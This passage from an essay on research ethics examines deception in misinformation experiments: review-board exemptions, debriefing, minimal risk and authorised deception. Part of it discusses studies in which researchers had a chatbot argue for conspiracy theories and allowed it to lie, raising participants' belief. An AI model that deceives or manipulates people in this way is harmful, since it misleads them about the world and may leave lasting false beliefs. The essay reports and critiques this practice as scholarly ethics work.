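6. **Is the intervention harmless, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact or to offend or embarrass people?** For this study, the answer depends on how much of the false belief the debriefing leaves behind.
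7. **Are the data anonymous, or would disclosing them do participants no damage?** If neither is true, a board has to check the privacy safeguards.
8. **If the study is not exempt, does it meet the five conditions for changing consent?** The second condition invites the board to ask why the team cannot simply tell people that the chatbot may lie.
9. **Has the team minimised the risks, and are the remaining risks reasonable given what the study could teach?** A board could ask here whether a less dangerous subject than vaccines would do.

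A study that passes the first seven is exempt, and the board need not consider the last two. University boards can set their own requirements. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, guidance from Brigham Young University's board, requires investigators to justify the deception, show that the alternatives are inadequate and provide a timeline for the debriefing.

The committee's worked examples show how it judges harm. It would exempt a study in which restaurant customers agree to a survey, learn that researchers are withholding some details until the end, and then see one of two common tipping policies. It would not exempt a study in which a member of the research team poses as a prospective date on a simulated dating app and rejects the students using it. Those students have also agreed to some deception, but many would probably feel shame or humiliation, and the committee expects the debriefing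 itself to provoke such feelings. None of its nine examples involves a false belief about the outside world, though such a belief may cause no distress.

The last question in the list covers only risks to participants. If a participant repeats the chatbot's claims to her sister, who then refuses the vaccine, the approval criteria don't cover the harm to the sister. Institutions do have to report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but only after the problems occur. Under the regulation, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board should not count the chance that propagandists might learn from a paper on persuasive chatbots as a research risk.

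### Why MIT could exempt the conspiracy experiments

MIT's ethics committee deemed all four conspiracy studies by Costello and colleagues exempt. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and the consent form included a warning that information in the study might not be accurate. The article does not name the category of exemption. It was most likely the one for benign interventions, because the exemption for surveys covers only research limited to tests, surveys, interviews or observation, and these studies also used a chatbot to try to change participants' minds.

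Whether the studies needed authorised deception depends on how broadly one reads the exemption. Its deception clause concerns "the nature or purposes of the research", while the chatbot's false claims were about subjects such as chemtrails and the Kennedy assassination. On a narrow reading, the clause does not apply to these claims, so researchers could tell participants falsehoods about the world without first getting their agreement to be misled, provided that the researchers were honest about the study itself and met the conditions on harm.

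On a broader reading, people do not know the nature of such a study unless they know that the chatbot has been instructed to persuade them and is allowed to lie. Participants seem to have learned this only from the disclosure after the conversation. The warning in the consent form would then have to count as their authorisation to be deceived, and it is rather weak for that purpose. The warning was that information might not be accurate, which a reader could easily take to mean that chatbots make mistakes.

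The HHS committee's examples leave it unclear which studies count as deceptive. The committee treats the restaurant study as deceptive because customers do not know what the survey is about. But it would also exempt a study in which business students attempt a word puzzle that has no solution, without discussing deception.

The broader reading seems closer to the clause's purpose, since a person deciding whether to join would probably care more about being lied to than about the exact hypothesis. On either reading, the studies also had to be harmless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The detailed correction is the best reason to think they met these conditions, but the exemption does not require a correction, or require anyone to check its wording before the study begins. Costello and colleagues did far more than the Common Rule required, and another team could have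 run the same conversations under the same exemption with a much poorer debriefing.

### Professional codes

Psychologists must also follow their profession's codes, which are stricter about deception. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about a study they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

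Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing more generally, requires psychologists to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the study and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions "of which the psychologists are aware". A psychologist who invents a false story knows that some participants may believe it, but she won't find out whether any still do after the debriefing unless she asks. The standard gives her no reason to ask, and arguably a small reason not to, since she may not have to do anything further for participants whose remaining false beliefs she never discovers.

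If researchers have good grounds to delay or withhold debriefing, standard 8.08 requires them to take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. The 1982 principle that Athabasca University reproduces was stricter, requiring investigators who withheld information to monitor the study and ensure that it harmed nobody.

Canada's national policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2), allows changes to consent only for minimal-risk research, as the Common Rule does. Unlike the Common Rule, it names debriefing explicitly. Whenever possible, practicable and appropriate, researchers who alter consent must debrief participants and let them refuse consent afterwards and withdraw their data. The Common Rule has no such provision for withdrawing data. TCPS 2 also defines minimal risk more specifically, because it compares a study's risks with those in the parts of participants' everyday lives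 that relate to the research. A study of false news would be compared with the false news that its participants already see.

The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* puts more weight on how participants react when they learn of the deception. Under the code, the deception was inappropriate if they feel discomfort or anger, or object. This standard does more to protect people who mind having been misled than people who don't mind but still half-believe the false story.

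None of these rules or codes requires evidence that a debriefing worked, so a researcher can comply with all of them without measuring residual effects.

### What researchers report doing

Judging by published articles, practice falls short of even these requirements. Greene and colleagues screened 5,699 records and reviewed 346 articles, excluding studies of eyewitness memory and studies whose false claims were openly hypothetical. Fewer than 30 per cent of the articles reported a debriefing, only one reported testing it, and three mentioned warning participants about misinformation beforehand.

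About a quarter of the articles appeared in psychology journals, and 41 per cent of those reported a debriefing, which implies about 23 per cent for the rest. The professional codes may explain part of the difference, since they bind psychologists but not researchers in fields such as political science or computer science.

Many researchers also do not think they are exposing anyone to misinformation. About 40 per cent of the articles reported surveys in which people rated a list of myths, and judging by the emails that Greene and colleagues received, the researchers who ran them often saw no need for a debriefing. Greene and colleagues disagree, because a false claim left uncorrected in a university's questionnaire may gain credibility from the university's name.

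They make ten recommendations. One is their advice to prefer low-risk topics, and several match the model debriefing, such as explaining why the study used misinformation and refuting each claim specifically. The others are more practical:

- Correct only the claims that a participant actually saw, because people may distrust a debriefing that lists stories they don't remember.
- Keep facts apart from opinions, for example by correcting a claim about climate science without endorsing a particular policy on emissions.
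- Point people to expert sources.
- Test whether they have understood the debriefing.
- Let them withdraw their data.
- Make sure that everyone who saw the false claims can see the debriefing.
- Describe the debriefing in the article and publish its text.

The comprehension test comes closest of the ten to checking the outcome. It would identify a participant who skipped the correction. Like the compulsory "I affirm" button, though, it can't show whether someone who understood the correction also believes it.

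### People who leave before the debriefing

Online participants can close the browser partway through a study. Those who leave after seeing the false claim but before the correction keep the belief and never learn that the researchers made the claim up.

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* examines whether online studies that deceive participants debrief those who leave early. It draws on a meta-analysis of 770 studies of prosocial behaviour, 266 of which had actively given participants false information. Of those 266, 42 were online studies in published articles. The articles mentioned a debriefing for 14 of the 42, always at the end of the task or survey, and did not mention a safeguard for people who left early in any of them. Just over half of the authors answered a follow-up enquiry, and all who did confirmed that drop-outs had received no debriefing.

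The article concludes that such studies violate the profession's ethical standards. Standard 8.07 supports this conclusion, since it requires researchers to explain the deception to participants and makes no exception for those who leave. Researchers can usually try to send a correction, even though they cannot force anyone to read it, and these researchers apparently did not try.

Drop-outs also limit what even an excellent debriefing can achieve. Suppose that a tenth of the people who see a false claim leave before the correction, and that the claim affected them as much as everyone else. If the debriefing works perfectly for those who stay, the average effect across everyone exposed is still a tenth of what it was, even though the effect among people who finished the study is zero.

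Greene and colleagues suggest a prominent button that lets people leave the study early and takes them to the full debriefing. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* calls this risky, because it works only if people press the button instead of closing the window. A script can display the debriefing when the window closes, but some browsers block such scripts. Contacting everyone who started the study is safer. Researchers can collect email addresses separately from the data, or send messages through the recruitment platform if the platform does not let them collect addresses. Greene and colleagues have sent debriefings to drop-outs and report a surprising amount of positive feedback from participants and no complaints.

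In the conspiracy studies, Costello and colleagues write that every participant who heard the case for a theory completed the correction before leaving. That claim can hardly include people who closed the browser during the conversation, and the main text describes no procedure for reaching them. Attrition was similar whichever side the chatbot argued, which makes the comparison between the two groups more trustworthy but doesn't help participants who saw fabricated evidence and left before the correction.

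### AI research and the state of guidance

Researchers who study AI persuasion often publish at computer science conferences, where reporting is even sparser. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to analyse every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). About 9 per cent of the papers included original data collected from people.

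| Share of those papers reporting | NeurIPS | AAAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Participants' consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |

McKee calls the count exploratory, and a language model will have misread some papers. Researchers may also have done more than they reported, as those who answered Greene and colleagues' survey said they had. Some of the people in these studies were crowdworkers labelling data, and many AI researchers do not regard such workers as participants. Still, the gap between the two conferences is too large for a few misread papers to explain.

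McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, advises AI researchers to avoid deception if possible and, if they have a strong reason to use it, to debrief participants with corrected information as soon as data collection ends. He notes that companies have set up ethics bodies outside the IRB system, including one at Microsoft Research in 2013 and one at Google DeepMind in 2019. Such bodies can review studies that the Common Rule does not cover, but a company's commercial interests may conflict with its duties to participants.

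Regulators seem to have issued little or no guidance specifically on AI persuasion experiments. As of June 2026, the Common Rule had no provision on them, so review boards have to apply rules written for other kinds of study.

The American Psychological Association is revising its ethics code. Its December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), lists artificial intelligence among the areas the code covers and adds a section of standards on technology. Sixty-six groups commented on the draft, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), which expected the association to review the responses and then release another draft for public comment. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when the association's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, included a session on the current draft.

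Review boards can ask whether a debriefing works under existing rules. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a board require changes to a non-exempt study before approving it. The board could ask for a small pilot that compares debriefed participants with people who never saw the false claims, and approve the full study only if the difference is small. The Common Rule gives boards no such opportunity when a study is exempt.

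## Is planting a false belief a minimal risk?

A review board can waive or alter consent only if a study poses no more than minimal risk, which under US rules means roughly the harm or discomfort of ordinary life. If planting a false belief poses more risk than that, many misinformation experiments could not go ahead in their present form.

The argument that planting a false belief is a minimal risk is that people come across false claims all the time and often don't believe them. One more false claim rarely changes what anyone does, and the researcher, unlike most websites, then corrects it. Greene and colleagues make the first two points when they warn against overstating the risks to participants.

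The first point is weaker than it sounds, because entirely invented news is rarer than misleading content in general. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that Americans saw an average of 1.14 fake news stories during the whole 2016 presidential campaign. The Irish news readers saw two in one sitting. Whether the risk is minimal therefore depends largely on whether brief exposure really has so little effect.

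### What brief exposure does to behaviour

The first session of the Irish study, which Greene and Murphy reported in *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior* (2021), had 3,746 participants. The contact-tracing story made people about 5 per cent less willing to download the app, but the story about a vaccine whistleblower did not significantly change their willingness to get vaccinated. Writing for Nieman Lab, Greene said that the stories seemed to change behaviour, "but not dramatically so". (Strictly, the researchers measured what people intended to do.)

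In June 2021, de Saint Laurent and colleagues showed three headlines to each of 1,269 people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. In one group, one of the headlines was an invented story against vaccination, such as a report that a former Pfizer employee had died in a suspicious crash just before he could reveal dangerous side effects. In a second group, one was an invented story in favour of vaccination. The third group saw only true, neutral news. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to get vaccinated was 4.99 in the group that saw an anti-vaccine story, 5.01 in the group that saw a pro-vaccine story and 4.96 in the group that saw only neutral news.

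Because people may have found the invented headlines unconvincing, the researchers also tried true ones, such as a report that the rate of rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine had doubled. They again found no significant effect. In a third experiment, with 1,548 people, some participants saw the same invented headline twice, about three days apart. Repetition made the hostile headlines seem more accurate (2.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.18 after a single viewing) but did not lower the average intention to get vaccinated.

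These results support the minimal-risk argument, but only for people who have already made up their minds. By June 2021 the participants had been hearing about the vaccines for months, and if true news about blood clots did not change their minds, a false headline was unlikely to. A false claim is more likely to influence people who have no settled view, as with an app that the health service had not yet released.

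By contrast, intentions to get vaccinated fell in an earlier experiment, in which Loomba and colleagues showed people five false items about COVID-19 vaccines. The study ran in September 2020 with 8,001 participants. de Saint Laurent and colleagues suggest that people may have answered differently because no vaccine was available yet, or because the researchers asked after every item whether it had made them less inclined to get one. The first explanation now looks weaker, because Clayton and colleagues repeated the Loomba study in spring 2022, long after the vaccines had arrived, and hesitancy still rose by 14.3 percentage points.

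The number of false items may explain part of the difference. If so, one headline does little, but a board can infer less from that about a study that shows people five headlines or has a chatbot argue with them for ten messages.

There is little direct evidence on whether false beliefs change behaviour. de Saint Laurent and colleagues knew of only two studies linking fake news to what people did outside an experiment, and both compared regions instead of individuals. One found no significant effect on populist voting, and the other concluded that misinformation had affected how people responded to the pandemic. Greene and Murphy describe less reassuring laboratory experiments, in which researchers tried to convince people that a particular food had once made them sick. Many came to believe it, and some then avoided the food when the experimenters offered it.

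### How participants feel about it

Most participants don't seem to mind much. *How do participants feel about the ethics of rich false memory studies?* (Murphy, Maher and colleagues, 2023) reports on 175 people from a study in which researchers suggested a false childhood memory, including some relatives who had helped with the study. They were generally positive about it, and the vast majority said they would have taken part even if they had known its real aim. Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013), in *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, found that misleading instructions and false feedback didn't harm people's mood or their trust in researchers, whereas an experimenter who behaved unprofessionally harmed both.

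Participants also seldom withdraw their data. The first vaccine-headline experiment had 1,608 participants. When the researchers asked them after the debriefing whether they still consented, three refused. In the third experiment, 22 of 1,685 refused.

Support for deception may be shallower than this suggests. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, surveyed 1,209 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 78 per cent said researchers should be allowed to mislead people about what a study is for. But when paid for accurate guesses, the workers estimated on average that 54 per cent of their fellow workers would agree. Among those who had never knowingly been in a deceptive study, the average guess was only 44 per cent. Rahwan and colleagues interpret the low guesses as a sign of disquiet, although the workers may just have misjudged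 their peers. Of the 132 people with no known experience of deceptive studies, 31 per cent expected deception to reduce their trust in researchers.

The survey also found that people worry less about a false account of a study's purpose than about false feedback on themselves or hidden filming. People who tolerate this mild deception may not tolerate being told false claims about vaccines.

These attitudes are better evidence about discomfort than about harm, because someone who still believes the false story has no reason to feel that it harmed her.

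### Whose daily life?

The legal definition of minimal risk does not say whose daily life a board should compare a study's risks with. If it means the participant's own, researchers could impose more risk on people who already face greater risks. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that a daily-life standard would seem to allow enormous risks for children in war zones, and that South Africa's Medical Research Council therefore specifies the daily lives of people in a stable society. In a study that induces false beliefs, the equivalent would be a participant whose relatives send her vaccine rumours every morning. If the board used her own daily life as the standard, it could approve more false claims for her than for her neighbour, even though she may be closer to refusing a vaccine.

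A common standard avoids this problem. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* describes daily risks as those that most or all of us run, often without thinking, such as walking to a shop. But even this standard may permit too much risk, since *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards* notes that ordinary life is typically more dangerous than what review boards allow. In *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) object more generally to equating a study's risk with what social media users would have encountered anyway, because the same content can affect users very differently.

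In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, which is about medical research with children, Binik (2017) argues that ordinary risks are acceptable because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the ability to live a meaningful life. That seems to cover the risk of occasionally believing something false, because nobody could read the news or talk to strangers without running it. The argument applies less well to the risk of being deceived by a skilled liar who chooses his arguments to suit his listener. People meet liars in ordinary life too, but they would give up nothing worthwhile by avoiding them.

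The definition of minimal risk compares amounts of harm, however familiar or strange the activity, so the fact that many people now talk to chatbots does not settle whether a tailored conversation with a dishonest AI persuader qualifies. The conversation's effect on people's beliefs has to be compared with the effect of ordinary encounters with false claims. In the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot's case for a theory raised belief by 12 to 14 points on average before the correction, while a single false headline about vaccines had no measurable effect on intentions. On that evidence, a board should not treat the conversation as one more false story. If dishonest AI persuaders become common, the daily-life standard would become more permissive, although the harm to each participant would be no smaller.

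### What a small average leaves out

Equally strong false beliefs can differ greatly in the harm they do. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene and colleagues contrast a witness who comes to believe that a green car was blue with someone who comes to believe that vaccines are dangerous. A false belief about a film star's marriage seldom leads to any decision, but one about a vaccine can affect whether someone keeps an appointment next week, and the correction may come too late.

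Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. The first vaccine-headline experiment had roughly 420 people in each group, so the difference between two groups had a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If the hostile headline had made eight people in its group drop from 7 to 3 on the intention scale, the group's average would have fallen by less than 0.1, and the researchers would still have reported no effect. Nothing suggests this happened, but the experiment could not have ruled it out.

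Some evidence suggests that the effects vary from person to person. In the Irish study, people who formed a false memory of the events in a story changed their intentions more than those who only read it, although they may already have been more inclined to believe the story. In the first conspiracy study, the chatbot's arguments raised belief by 40 points or more in 7 per cent of the people who heard them.

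Participants may also pass the false belief on to people whom researchers cannot debrief because they do not know who they are. In a single-session study, a participant has little chance to repeat the claim before hearing the correction, so the spread depends mostly on how much of the belief survives the correction. Two-session studies are riskier because participants can repeat the claim between sessions. In the third vaccine-headline experiment, 1,157 people entered the groups that would see headlines twice, and 853 took part in the second session before the researchers closed it. About two thirds of the 1,157 had read an invented headline, and even those who returned had two to four days to pass it on uncorrected. In their review, Greene and colleagues urge particular care with false claims that people are likely to share.

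### Eighty-four people in a thousand

After a standard debriefing, vaccine hesitancy in the experiment by Clayton and colleagues was still 8.4 percentage points higher than in the placebo group. Treating that as a share of people, the arithmetic for a study that exposes 1,000 similar participants is:

*0.084 × 1,000 = 84 additional hesitant people*

The 95 per cent interval for the residual effect is 27 to 141 people. The estimate of 84 is a net figure, so if the debriefing made some people less hesitant than they would have been, the study made more than 84 others hesitant. Some of those others may have changed their minds by the evening.

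A board could judge this result per person, by the risk to a single participant regardless of how many take part, or in aggregate, by the total harm the study can be expected to do. The table applies both approaches to residual effects of zero, 2 and 8 points, assuming purely for illustration that one in ten of the additional hesitant people misses a vaccination as a result.

| Residual effect | Additional hesitant people per 1,000 | Additional missed vaccinations per 1,000 | Per-person reading | Aggregate reading |
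|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | Minimal | Minimal |
| 2 points | 20 | 2 | Minimal if a missed dose seldom does much harm | Depends on the number of participants |
| 8 points | 80 | 8 | Doubtful | More than minimal |

At 2 points, a participant has one chance in 500 of missing a vaccination because of the study. For a healthy young adult who can easily get the dose later, that is a small risk. At 8 points the chance is one in 125, which would be hard to dismiss if the participant were an older person who needs the protection.

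Ordinary life does not change beliefs this fast, so the per-person case for calling these risks minimal has to depend on how little harm follows. If 8 per cent of confident people became hesitant each day and none recovered, more than nine in ten would be hesitant within a month. At 2 per cent a day, nearly half would be. Someone who thinks a false belief about one's health is a harm even if it leads to nothing else should therefore consider both the 2-point and the 8-point study more than minimal risk.

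The per-person reading fits the wording of the rule better, because the risks of daily life are risks to individuals. It also avoids the odd result that a harmless questionnaire would stop being a minimal risk once enough people had filled it in. Total harm fits more naturally under a separate requirement, that a study's risks be reasonable given what researchers could learn from it. But a board does not have to apply that requirement to an exempt study, so researchers could run a very large exempt experiment, with a small risk to each participant, without anyone adding up the harm.

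Adding up the expected harm across participants would affect how many people a researcher recruits. Going from 1,000 exposed participants to 2,000 doubles the expected number of additional hesitant people, but it shrinks the margin of error by only about 30 per cent, even if the comparison group also doubles. But recruiting too few people to answer the study's question causes harm without any benefit.

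It is also hard to tell which row of the table a study belongs in. If about 30 per cent of people are hesitant anyway, a pilot with 200 people in each group has a margin of error of about 9 points, too wide to tell a residual effect of 8 points from zero. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,000 people per group, and if the true effect is 2 points, the pilot itself leaves 80 more people hesitant. Researchers need fewer participants if they know their earlier opinions, which accounted for more than half of the variation in vaccination intentions in the third headline experiment. A small pilot could still catch a debriefing that fails badly.

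### Above or below the line

Five features of a study should carry most of the weight in a board's decision.

| Feature | Points towards minimal risk | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Nobody will act on the belief | The belief could affect health, money or a vote, especially soon |
| Strength of persuasion | One headline among several | Many false claims, or a conversation tailored to the participant |
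| Vulnerability | Adults with settled views and little at stake | People who are undecided, or for whom a wrong decision is dangerous |
| Reach | Few participants, one session, a dull claim | Many participants, days before the correction, a claim worth repeating |
| Correction | Tested on similar claims against people who never saw them | Vague, or never tested |

A harmless topic can make up for almost everything else, so a board should not just count the features on each side. In the theft experiments, the typical debriefing left most of the false memory in place, but it hardly matters if a student still thinks that a stranger's jacket was red. Strong persuasion matters far more when the belief could lead to a dangerous decision, and researchers often look for undecided people because their views can change.

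By these standards, a single invented headline about coffee, followed by a specific correction, is a minimal risk. The first vaccine-headline experiment, in which each participant saw at most one false headline and then a page explaining what was false and why, was probably a minimal risk too. Five false items about vaccines followed by a vague debriefing are more than a minimal risk, given the 8.4 points that remained. For a chatbot that argues against vaccination with undecided parents, a board has no measurement of the residual effect, so it should treat the risk as more than minimal until researchers have tested the correction, starting with a subject on which a lasting false belief would do little damage.

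## Can people consent to being misled?

Suppose that every reader in the study of the contact-tracing story reached the debriefing, that the story had no residual effect afterwards, and that nobody avoided the app or repeated the rumour in the meantime. The study would have left nobody worse off. But the researchers would still have told people something false without asking them first, and a participant might object to that even if she no longer believed the story.

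Um makes this objection by distinguishing harming people from wronging them. On Um's account, people have a right not to be deceived, based on their interest in being in touch with reality. A liar can violate this right without harming anyone. For example, someone who lies to a woman about her bank balance violates it even if she had no plans for the money.

If the wrong is failing to ask for consent, debriefing comes too late to prevent it. Um compares this to taking someone's money without permission. Paying it back the next day does not turn the theft into a loan. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, similarly compare debriefing to compensation for negligence, which makes up for the damage but doesn't cancel the violation of a person's rights.

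Um doubts that even an apology helps, because researchers who plan the deception and the apology together would evidently do the same again. That seems too strong, since a doctor who misses an appointment to treat an emergency can sincerely apologise even though she would make the same choice next time. Her apology acknowledges that the patient had a claim on her, although it doesn't remove that claim. *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* calls for roughly this kind of acknowledgement in a debriefing.

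Um accepts that other considerations, such as an urgent medical discovery, can override the right, so it does not rule out all deception by researchers. But the safeguard argument gives this wrong no weight, because it moves directly from the absence of lasting harm to the conclusion that valuable research is justified.

### Critics and defenders

The psychologist Herbert Kelman worried mainly about deception becoming routine. In *Human use of human subjects* (1967), he accepted that there were good reasons for deception in many experiments and that psychologists probably could not study some important problems without it. But he expected participants to grow more distrustful, so that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes".

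In *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research* (1972), Kelman distinguished public concerns about how social researchers treat people from concerns about what the research produces, above all the fear that some groups will use it to manipulate others. Someone who learns that she helped test a persuasive chatbot might have either concern. She may not mind having been lied to but still regret contributing to the project.

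The psychologist Diana Baumrind criticised Milgram's obedience research in 1964 and remained a strict opponent of deception. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, quote her as conceding in 1985 that "absence of full disclosure does not constitute intentional deception". By that distinction, a researcher may keep quiet about the hypothesis but may not tell participants that an invented news story is true.

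Defenders reply that deception does little harm and that some socially important behaviour can't be studied without it. One of them, Allan Kimmel, concluded in 1998 that most of the evidence shows that deceived participants don't resent it and that suspicion has negligible effects on their behaviour. The American Psychological Association's code takes a similar approach. Clarke's *Justifying Deception* describes the code as encouraging a form of cost-benefit analysis, in which a study's value can outweigh the loss of informed consent if the burdens on participants are not significant.

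Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, argues that nobody can do this calculation properly. His main example is a study in which Fleming gave people a questionnaire supposedly about their general health, but was interested only in their answers about alcohol. When he told them this, a third were upset. Two thirds of those people supported the study and would have taken part in such research again, and Fleming concluded that the deception was acceptable. Wendler points out that the others who were upset, a ninth of all participants, were not willing to take part again, even though the deception was very mild.

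Wendler also thinks such surveys understate the harm, because people dislike seeing themselves as victims. Few participants know enough about a study's value to say whether it made up for the deception. And researchers who measure the harm by asking people afterwards can't find out whether they should run a study until they have run it. This last problem is less serious than Wendler suggests, since researchers can often learn from earlier studies that used a similar deception. Still, a benefit to science doesn't compensate the particular people who were upset.

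### The economists' rule

Experimental economists have effectively banned deception. They allow researchers to withhold information from participants, but not to give them false information. Their main concern is data quality. A participant who expects lies may respond to what she guesses the experiment is about instead of to the instructions, and she could come to expect lies just by hearing about other people's experiments.

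Hertwig and Ortmann found that deception was still common in social psychology, where 63 of 117 studies in the 2002 volume of one leading journal used it. They also question the evidence that it does no damage. Christensen concluded in an influential 1988 review that participants do not seem to mind being misled, but he left out an earlier study of his own in which people who knew they had taken part in a manipulative experiment tried to resist manipulation in later ones.

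The Irish studies partly support the economists' concern, since debriefed readers were warier of invented news afterwards. A thorough debriefing may therefore make people less useful to the next research team. Each team gets the full benefit of its own deception, while every other team that recruits from the same people shares the disadvantage. A ban on deception makes sense as a way to protect the shared pool of participants, even if no participant has been harmed or would complain.

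However, a complete ban would rule out nearly every experiment in which people read invented news as if it were real. Wendler instead proposes labeling deceptive studies. If every deceptive study carried a notice, people could trust the instructions in a study without one.

### Agreeing in advance

Wendler originally called this idea second-order consent, because people agree to the use of deception without learning what it is. The consent form he drafted says that several details of the study "have been intentionally misdescribed", promises an explanation at the end and reminds people that they can refuse because they dislike the deception. Miller and colleagues use the name authorised deception, and their version makes four points:

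- The investigators have deliberately misdescribed certain aspects of the study.
- They need to do so to get valid results.
- An independent ethics committee has determined that the form gives an accurate account of the major risks and benefits.
- An investigator will explain the misdescribed aspects at the end.

In 1996, Wendler left out any reassurance about risk because he feared it would make people worry about dangers that did not exist. But he recognised that people who learn of a deception may suspect that it hides a risk, and that reassurance would then be useful.

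Authorised deception adds to the conditions in the American Psychological Association's code without replacing them. Wendler also insists that researchers must never deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part.

The notice also protects people with objections that the researchers could not have foreseen. Wendler describes an experiment on aggression by Don Cherek, in which participants tried to earn points at a computer while someone at another computer, who was really just a program, supposedly stole them. Someone who objected to computer games on religious grounds would have had no reason to mention it, because the researchers had told her she was playing against a person. A man whose brother died after refusing a vaccine might refuse to read anti-vaccine stories for research, but he has no reason to say so to a team that claims to be studying news habits.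 If he knows that the description of the study is partly false, he can ask about it or decline to take part.

One objection is that people can't give informed consent to a lie unless they know what the lie is. Wendler answers that nobody knows everything about any study, and that consent is valid as long as the missing information would not have changed the person's decision. Um thinks this kind of "global" consent is too abstract and suggests two ways to make it more specific:

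- **Disjunctive informing.** Researchers list the possibilities without saying which one applies. A participant in a drug trial might learn that her pill is either an active drug or sugar.
- **Domain specification.** Researchers say what subject the deception will concern. Poker players implicitly agree to bluffing about the cards they hold, but not to someone hiding a card in his sleeve.

To authorise deception about the world, a consent form has to mention it explicitly, so this greater detail is particularly important in misinformation research. Wendler and Miller's statements cover false descriptions of the study. A participant who reads that investigators have misdescribed "certain aspects of the study" will probably suspect the stated purpose or the other players. She is unlikely to suspect that a news story about a vaccine is invented, because the story isn't an aspect of the study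 in any ordinary sense.

Where the deception occurs also matters. O'Neil (2013) distinguishes deception that serves a study's method from deception that induces people to join the study, and considers the second far more problematic. The invented app story served the method. But if people joined only because the recruitment page hid that they would be reading false stories, the researchers also used deception to recruit them.

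### Does the warning change the results?

Researchers' most common practical worry is that people who expect deception will look for it. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* notes that participants would try to work out which parts of the study were misdescribed, with unpredictable effects on the main question. Miller and colleagues discuss two experiments that found no difference between warned and unwarned participants.

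In 1974, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students that they would receive between two and eight painful electric shocks at random times after a red light came on. No shocks followed. Students who had read beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious as the others, judging by their own reports, pulse and breathing rates.

This result has little bearing on false news. Students who think the shocks might be fake still have good reason to be nervous in case they are real, whereas thinking a story might be fake is a good reason to believe it less. The warning was also weak, because it was about psychology experiments in general and not the one the students were in.

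In a 1986 experiment, Wiener and Erker gave 68 psychology undergraduates transcripts from a real rape trial and told some of them the true verdict and others a false one. Half of the students had signed a consent form with the warning "you may be purposefully misinformed". The warned and unwarned students did not differ in how they assigned responsibility for the rape.

But the sample was small. If the students were evenly divided, there were only 17 for each combination of warning and verdict. With groups of that size, the experiment could reliably have detected that the warning weakened the effect of the false verdict only if the reduction was very large, about 1.4 standard deviations. Miller and colleagues add that psychology students may expect deception anyway, so the unwarned students may not have been very trusting.

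In research on misinformation, specific warnings reduced the continued influence effect more than general ones did, which is another reason to expect a difference. But Wegner and colleagues found that false feedback still affected people they had warned about it, so a more informative warning will probably reduce a false claim's effect further but not remove it.

Wendler argues that the warning can't distort comparisons much, because every group in a study receives it. That is true if the warning changes all the groups equally. In a misinformation study it probably won't, because it gives people a reason to resist the false story, and the placebo group has no false story to resist. The estimated effect of the story would therefore shrink. The estimate would still be sound for people who have been told to expect lies, but most people who encounter false news have had no such warning.

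Miller and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by adding a randomised comparison of consent forms to a placebo study. A misinformation study could do this with four groups, by giving participants either the usual form or an authorising one and then showing them either the false claim or a placebo. If the claim has about the same effect under both forms, later studies of that kind cannot justify using the usual form. If the effects differ, researchers at least know how much the authorising form changes their results. The test requires deceiving some people without warning them, so it makes most sense for a harmless claim and a design that many teams use.

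A warning may also put people off joining. The one clinical study that Miller and colleagues cite found no substantial effect on enrolment, although the researchers told patients only that they were withholding some details of the study's purpose. Miller and colleagues argue that if many people did refuse, it would show that those people did not want to be deceived, which would strengthen the case for warning them. Wendler allows that people might instead refuse because they wrongly imagine hidden dangers. In either case, the people who still join may be unusually trusting or unusually confident that they can spot a lie, which would make the results harder to generalise.

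### Consenting to a dishonest chatbot

Miller and colleagues criticise a study of the stimulant dexamfetamine whose consent form warned that some information "may be inaccurate". The researchers planned to tell some participants that they were taking a drug when they were taking a placebo, and the reverse. Miller and colleagues call the warning an understatement at best, and think the form should have said that the researchers would mislead some participants.

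The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues used a very similar warning. It also left out that the chatbot would argue at length for one side and, in the first two studies, that it was allowed to lie. By Wendler's own test, researchers may not hide such facts if knowing them would affect people's decision to join.

Both of Um's suggestions fit this design well, because chance decides which side the chatbot takes. A consent form could say:

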